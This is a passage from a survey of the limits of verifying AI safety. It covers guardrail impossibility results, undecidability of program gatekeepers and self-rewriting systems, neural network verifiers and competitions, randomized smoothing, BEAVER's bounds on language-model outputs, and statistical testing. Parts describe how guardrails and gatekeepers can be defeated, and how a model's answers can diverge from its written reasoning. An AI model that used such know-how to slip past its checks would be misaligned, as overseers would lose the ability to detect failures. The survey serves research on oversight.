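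In its June 2026 announcement of the paper, NIST quotes Vassilev's conclusion that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". It also advises operators to keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. It is supported by the record of successful attacks, including a large public competition that Vassilev cites. Only about 3 per cent of the individual attacks in that competition succeeded, but nearly all the AI agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

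To show that guardrails must fail, one would have to prove that no guard can both reject harmful requests and accept harmless ones.

### Rulebooks for programs that agents write

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves an impossibility theorem about programs. An AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitting programs and one for forbidding them. Every verdict needs a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle assumes that the agent can write any program, that nothing limits running time or memory, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour.

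Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden operation, such as deleting a database. The number of steps after which a program breaks the rule serves as a certificate that it does, since one can check this by running the program for that long. But a program might run another program M on an input w and perform the forbidden operation only if M stops. A certificate that this program is safe would also certify that M never stops, and no rulebook can supply one for every M that runs forever. So a rulebook can cover all the unsafe programs, but none can cover all the safe ones without also covering some unsafe ones. The rules that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that a program must eventually answer every input are harder still. For each of them, no rulebook can be complete for the programs that obey the rule, and none can be complete for those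 that break it.

Programs that cause this difficulty can look ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program could test the even numbers in turn and perform the forbidden operation if it found an exception. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program, which is about as long as the rulebook's checking code, searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but has no certificate. This reasoning proves that the program is safe under that assumption. Someone could add the program to a larger rulebook,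 which would then fail to certify a different safe program.

The problem is decidable on real computers because they are finite. If a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for T steps and check whether it performs the forbidden operation. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. For any much faster gatekeeper, someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and performs the forbidden operation exactly when the verdict is "permitted", so the verdict is wrong either way.

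Even with no time limit, a program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If it hasn't misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has begun to repeat itself and will never misbehave. In principle, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee for finite machines. But exhaustive checking isn't practical, because even 300 bits (less than 40 bytes) allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle ran simulations to see how often they arise by chance. About 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But when Pérez-Acle wrote a program to defeat each gatekeeper, only the gatekeeper that ran programs for the full time limit classified its program correctly. Pérez-Acle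 acknowledges that random instructions are not a good model of what an AI agent would write, so these rates don't apply to real agents. But they suggest that the theorem matters mainly when someone is trying to fool the gatekeeper.

But a gatekeeper rarely has to accept every safe program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none it must refuse. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle also advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can confirm this.

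### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no fully general system, meaning one that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without restriction, can be certified as permanently safe. Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all such systems.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but denies that this helps. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee would have to hold in all such structures, because a system that rewrites itself might become any of them.

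If a system's code and data share a fixed memory of m bits, the system has at most 2ᵐ configurations, even if it rewrites its own code. The impossibility argument is stronger if the system can acquire more memory. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all statements, but a particular statement can still have a proof. For example, the proof that insertion sort is correct covers lists of every finite length.

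Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its successor, and let P be the safety property. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. It assumes that Φ is "P-disruptive", which means, among other things, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, which would reduce the system's capacity to improve itself.

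A system can have a lasting certificate even while a disruptive rule keeps changing its behaviour, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have one. Let P be the property of returning an even number for every input. Suppose that Φ adds 2n to a program's answer for each input n, and adds another 1 if the program's original answer to input 0 was not 0. This rule is disruptive, because it turns a program that always returns 2 into one that returns 2n + 3. But if the system starts as `return 2 * n`, it will then return 4n, 6n, 8n and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet its outputs are provably always even, because its answer to 0 remains 0, so Φ never adds the extra 1, and adding 2n to an even number gives an even number.

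Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns checkers that look at a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage. For any such checker that doesn't reject correct behaviour, some sequence of systems behaves correctly on the inputs the checker examines and wrongly on others. Dijkstra correctly made the same point about testing. But Gumbau Mezquita applies this limit to every checker that finishes in finite time, which leaves out checkers that read the code. Reading one line is enough to know that the doubling program returns an even number for every input.

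The paper uses the same limitation to argue that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on. A system that must supply a proof with each action or rewrite avoids this regress, because a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and points out that such a system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

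Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design described in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it meets its goals. Such a proof guarantees safety only to the extent that the measure includes safety.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) allows for mistakes instead of requiring proofs. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. At step n it accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ. The goal is

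Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

so that the total risk stays bounded while the system continues to accept improvements. The paper proves that this is impossible under some conditions and possible under others.

### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems. They propose that designers instead start from a finite set of components proved to have the desired property and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. If the property is returning only even numbers, one component could be a program that doubles a whole number, and the operations could be adding two outputs and multiplying an output by a whole number. Every program built this way returns only even numbers, so nobody needs to check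 the infinitely many possible programs one by one.

Melo and colleagues also require the system to stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed sequence of calculations. They then assume a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. For inputs of L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output. It takes much less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any that it rejects with a default answer that it accepts. The combined system then returns only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the network computes.

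Loops can break this guarantee. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An agent runs the model repeatedly in an outer loop, and if that loop never ends, there may be no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function, U = R − C, in which the penalty for running time, C, eventually exceeds any possible reward, R. The counter gives the stronger guarantee because it stops any system, while the penalty works only if the system maximises U, which training may not ensure.

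Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This holds only if the length of inputs is also limited, as in their example with L bits. Without that limit, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and return a forbidden output if M has stopped by then. The first program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever returns the forbidden output would mean deciding whether M halts, which is the halting problem. Rice showed in 1953 that his theorem applies even among functions that are defined for every input.

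The construction works with both limits in place. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Defining it requires a specification, which many of the tasks people give to language models lack.

Undecidability therefore rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible system. Designers can still develop a system and its proof together, and reject any design they can't prove correct. A language model with fixed weights, a limited prompt and a maximum output length is a finite computation, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine which outputs it can produce. The main obstacle for such a model is the amount of computation this search would need, rather than undecidability. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) counts this obstacle as an impossibility in its own right, but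 a hard worst case doesn't make every network and property hard to check.

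## Proving properties of the network itself

After training, a network with fixed weights is an ordinary mathematical function f, and we can try to prove things about it no matter how it came about. The standard problem names a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, and asks for a proof that

f(x) ∈ S for every x in X

For example, X could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness step per pixel, and S could contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to determine whether every input in X produces an output in S. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside S), or no answer if it runs out of time. For many networks it finishes within minutes.

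### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y is at most 1, because the method ignores how h₁ and h₂ are related and allows both to be 1 at once. That can't happen, since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is the larger input and h₂ only when x₂ is.

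Splitting the problem into two cases recovers this fact. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 always holds.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier first computes a bound for all of X. If the bound is too weak, the verifier divides the problem in two, either by splitting X into smaller regions or by assuming that the input to some ReLU is positive in one half and negative in the other. It then bounds each half and drops a branch once its bound is strong enough to prove the property there. The proof is complete when no branches remain. A verifier usually also tests individual inputs, since a single violation disproves the property.

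Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, so that the bounds still depend on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

and proves the property without any splitting. But the lines leave slack elsewhere. When the two inputs are equal, y is 0, while the lines allow anything up to 1. In a deep network each layer inherits the slack of the layers before it, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting.

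### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and negative ReLU inputs, so splitting may take exponentially long. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but a method for finding one quickly in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast general method.

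The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. Write 1 for true, 0 for false and 1 − c for "not c". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. Adding up these values for all n clauses gives an output that reaches n exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore always solve the puzzle quickly.

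The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, but a verifier usually deals with ranges. Katz and colleagues give extra nodes to exclude the values in between, but these would still allow ½. A simple fix is to also require that x − ReLU(2x − 1) equal 0 for each input x. This expression equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

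Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

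Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the situations between them untested. Reluplex instead checked whole ranges of situations. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It was also used to check a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It proved this limit for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computation and timed out on four others.

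The counterexamples were just as informative. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed for 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault lay in the specification. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

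All these results concern the network's advice. Whether an aircraft that follows that advice will avoid a collision depends on how aircraft move, which the network's weights don't describe.

### What verifiers can settle now

The collision-avoidance networks are now an easy benchmark. In the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The main track contained 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics chips, settled 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

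| Networks | Weights per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller is stable in a given region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class is the same throughout a box around rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
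| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives bounded changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier also settles a question when it finds a counterexample, so the 94 per cent measures how good the verifier is and has little to do with how safe the networks are. Nobody proved any robustness property of the traffic-sign classifiers. The questions also aren't a random sample of what engineers might want to know, because participants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and those who propose a benchmark often remove questions that are too easy.

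A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties and left more than a third of the transformer properties undecided. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. The transformers tested were simplified versions with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Another verifier, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That result is doubtful. The benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so it might not expose a false proof, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect.

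Training a network with verification in mind can make proofs easier, but it reduces accuracy. Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network trained for verification labelled 84 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent of all the test images would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

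The verifier is part of the trusted base, and verifiers have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. One benchmark has counterexamples placed where the usual searches miss them, and even the winner got an answer wrong there. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples over the whole track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although two researchers had built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. The correctness of the verifier's code would then matter much less, as with the unverified register allocator in CompCert.

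Rounding also complicates verification, because most verifiers assume exact real numbers while networks run in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very near the boundary can appear or vanish depending on how the computation is carried out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines the code that actually runs. Its benchmark has 912 pieces of code, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, existing software verifiers solved 11 per cent of the benchmark correctly and gave the wrong verdict on about 3 per cent.

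Researchers have also tried these methods on language models, but only small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. It certified 40 per cent of the samples at a perturbation size of 0.002, which is much smaller than the difference between one word and another. The certificates also depend on a safety multiplier. The researchers raised it from 1.5 to 2, until random sampling and deliberate attacks found no more false certificates, and this reduced the share of samples certified by 14 percentage points. These tests are good evidence that the certificates are correct, but they don't prove it.

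### Randomized smoothing

Bounds get looser with every layer, so a method that never looks inside the network can have an advantage. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify x, g considers many copies of x with random noise added and returns the class that f gives most often:

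g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class, A, and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns A for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

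The formula holds because a small shift of x shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds overlap. If x moves a distance d, the worst case for any f is that the copies in class A all lie on the side x moves away from. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first number is larger than the second, which is true when d is less than R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

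This theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Running f on a finite number of noisy copies of the input instead gives a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen confidence, say 99.9 per cent. In up to one case in a thousand, the bound may be wrong and the certified radius too large. If the bound is right, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses. Each certificate applies only to g, which needs many runs of f for every answer.

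In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of less than 0.5 in Euclidean distance. A change of about that size could alter one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by a third of a brightness step.

A certificate also doesn't establish that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certification procedure to measure attacks by the radius within which the smoothed classifier is sure to keep giving the wrong answer.

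### Bounds on what a language model will write

A language model returns a probability for each possible next token, and a program then picks tokens at random according to those probabilities. One can therefore fix a prompt and ask how likely the model is to write a response with some property. A program Φ, which researchers call an oracle, decides whether a complete response s is acceptable. The probability of s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

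μ(s) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × …

and the number we want, P, is the sum of μ(s) over all the responses that Φ accepts. Going through all of them is hopeless. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ responses of 32 tokens.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, make use of the fact that most of these responses have almost no probability. Their verifier, BEAVER, builds a tree in which each branch adds a token. At every step it takes the most probable sequence that is still unresolved. If the response is complete, BEAVER runs Φ on it. Otherwise it runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds these as branches. At any moment,

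accepted probability ≤ P ≤ accepted probability + unresolved probability

Suppose the first token can be "Yes" (0.7), "No" (0.2) or "Maybe" (0.1). After "Yes" the model stops with probability 0.9, so the complete response "Yes" has probability 0.63, and Φ accepts it. After "No" the model stops with probability 0.5, so the complete response "No" has probability 0.1, and Φ rejects it. The remaining probability of 0.27 is unresolved, so P lies between 0.63 and 0.90. These bounds hold whatever the rest of the tree contains, and continuing the search can only tighten them.

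The search stops when every unresolved sequence has a probability of at most the tolerance, ε, or when it reaches the limit on model runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs. But the tolerance applies to each unresolved sequence separately, so their total probability can still be large. A thousand sequences with a probability of 0.0003 each would satisfy a tolerance of 0.001 and still leave 30 per cent of the probability unresolved.

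The experiments tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, on three tasks of 300 prompts each. Most prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. In the toxicity task, responses could have up to 32 tokens, and the oracle was Detoxify, a trained classifier that scores text. A prompt counted as safe if the probability of an acceptable response was at least 0.9, and as risky otherwise. With ε = 0.001, the lower and upper bounds on this probability averaged 0.684 and 0.908 for Qwen3-4B. Wadhwa and colleagues could certify 142 of the 300 prompts as safe and 54 as risky, leaving 104 undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, they certified one prompt as safe and 279 as risky, leaving 20 undecided. In the insecure code task, 120 to 161 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

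Verification takes a moderate amount of computation. Each prompt took about two minutes, and running 32 at a time finished all 300 in under 25 minutes. Most of the models ran on one graphics chip. A simpler verifier that sampled whole responses and added up their probabilities certified only 34 risky toxicity prompts for Llama-3.3-70B under the same budget, because sampling the same response again doesn't improve the bounds.

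BEAVER can also test whether a model's answer matches the reasoning it writes first. In cases where the oracle accepted the code a model drafted in its reasoning, the answer that followed was still certifiably risky 22 per cent of the time for one reasoning model and 49 per cent for another, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the risk.

BEAVER's guarantee applies to a single prompt, and changing a word requires a new run. It covers only sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, up to the maximum length. The number of sequences to explore grows with that length, and 32 tokens is a sentence or two, whereas a chatbot often writes hundreds of words. Using BEAVER also requires the model's token probabilities, so only developers and users of open-weight models can use it.

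### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

All these methods would need less computation if we knew what the parts of a network do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out after training by working back from the weights to an algorithm people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, with one layer and about 8,300 weights each, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy averaged over all possible inputs.

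There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so a model can be run on every one. This gave an average accuracy of 0.9992 and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The method requires no understanding of the model, but each number added to the list multiplies the number of operations by more than 64.

The researchers then looked at how the models work. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these models, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest dominated, and the model copied it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly mattered, so the researchers didn't need to check every list of four numbers. They could check lists with at most three different values (the largest, the last and one other) and use these to bound the rest. The resulting proof took about 2²⁵ operations,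 four million times fewer than brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of 0.953. A proof that used more of the explanation took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.702.

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is incomplete. The main pattern in the attention weights was about 600 times as strong as the next, and what remained looked like noise. A proof must still account for that noise, and unless someone knows how its parts combine, the bound has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error grows quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual errors are small. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million. They name this as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models, where errors can build up across far more components.

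*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using the method for a second purpose, to judge explanations of a network. An accurate, simple explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound, so the proof's length and the bound's tightness indicate how good the explanation is. Interpretability researchers would benefit from such a measure, since plausible explanations of networks are easy to produce but hard to check.

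### The properties people want

Scale is only part of the gap between these results and a trustworthy assistant. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and in 2020 GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many weights. Verifiers have improved a great deal since 41 proofs took 110 hours, and they may go on improving, but someone must still supply X and S, however fast the verifier is.

ACAS Xu describes an encounter with five physical quantities, so engineers could specify whole regions of airspace and what the advice should be in each. Nobody can do this for photographs, so robustness proofs cover only small neighbourhoods around images that a person has already labelled. A new photograph of the same stop sign on a rainy day lies outside all of them. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, a rewording that nobody thought of can likewise fall outside the box around a sentence's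 rewordings. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample there may be harmless.

Safe outputs are harder still to define. Some useful properties of text can be specified exactly. In BEAVER's privacy task, a response failed if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection, and an operator could specify a list of secret addresses in the same way. The toxicity proof, however, is about Detoxify's score, so if Detoxify misses a veiled insult, the verifier will count it as acceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, but reply that benchmarks and other tests rely on the same oracles. That is a fair reply for automatic tests, but a tester can also ask people to read a few hundred responses. A verifier may have to classify thousands for a single prompt, which is too many to wait for people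 to judge.

Truthfulness doesn't have even a limited checker like Detoxify. Whether a statement is true depends on the world, and no program can recognise every true statement. Checkers do exist in narrower areas, where a compiler can tell whether code is valid and a proof assistant can tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. Even there, running the checker on each answer, as Melo and colleagues propose, is usually much less work than proving in advance that every answer will pass.

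## What testing can guarantee, in numbers

Tests can't show that a system is free of faults, but they can put an upper limit on its failure rate. The tester only has to run the system on enough inputs and judge the results. The tester doesn't need to look inside the system, so the method works as well for a model with a trillion weights as for one with a thousand.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose that a model fails on a random input with probability p. A tester draws n inputs independently, from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find out how high p could plausibly be after a clean run, the tester looks for the value at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

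(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. One failure among the n tests raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

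The network that sorted a million lists without a mistake thus fails on fewer than about 3 in a million lists of the same kind. Ten thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.0003, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If an agent needs 1,000 steps to finish a task and each step fails independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. However the failures are related, the chance can't exceed 1,000 × 0.0003, or 30 per cent. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, the tester would need about 300,000 tests of single steps without a failure.

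These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But they assume that the tests are independent, and ten thousand variations on a hundred prompts are not ten thousand independent tests. They also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Failure rates too low to test

The usual target for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Showing this with the 3/n bound, counting hours instead of tests, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the target is still reasonable because, at that rate, one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30 years,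 and each aircraft has many such systems. They note that the target as usually quoted leaves out software faults, and consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around the long wait. They calculated that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years, even with ten copies on test.

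One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the bugs already removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

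Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. This calculation depends on independence, but when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never meet tend to fail on the same ones. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence at the required level. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably reveal none.

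Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude from a clean run of t₀ hours. By their Bayesian calculation, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of running another ten hours without failing, but only a 50 per cent chance of running another thousand. To be confident after this test that the program will run for a million hours without failing, an observer must have been nearly that confident before the test began. A good record for the development method adds little confidence. If ten earlier products of the same method all succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is 11/12.

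A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long test run without failures. This is particularly relevant to language models because further training changes many weights at once, so test results for the old version are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

Software can be very reliable even when testing could not have shown it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, and they argue that nobody could have established such reliability beforehand by testing. Testing can establish more modest targets. A rate of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours to establish, which 100 copies running in parallel can complete in under two weeks. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying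 Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

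One exception suits language models rather well. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so three billion trials may be feasible. But somebody has to check whether all three billion answers are right. A computer can do this for code with a complete set of tests, but mostly can't for medical advice.

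### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

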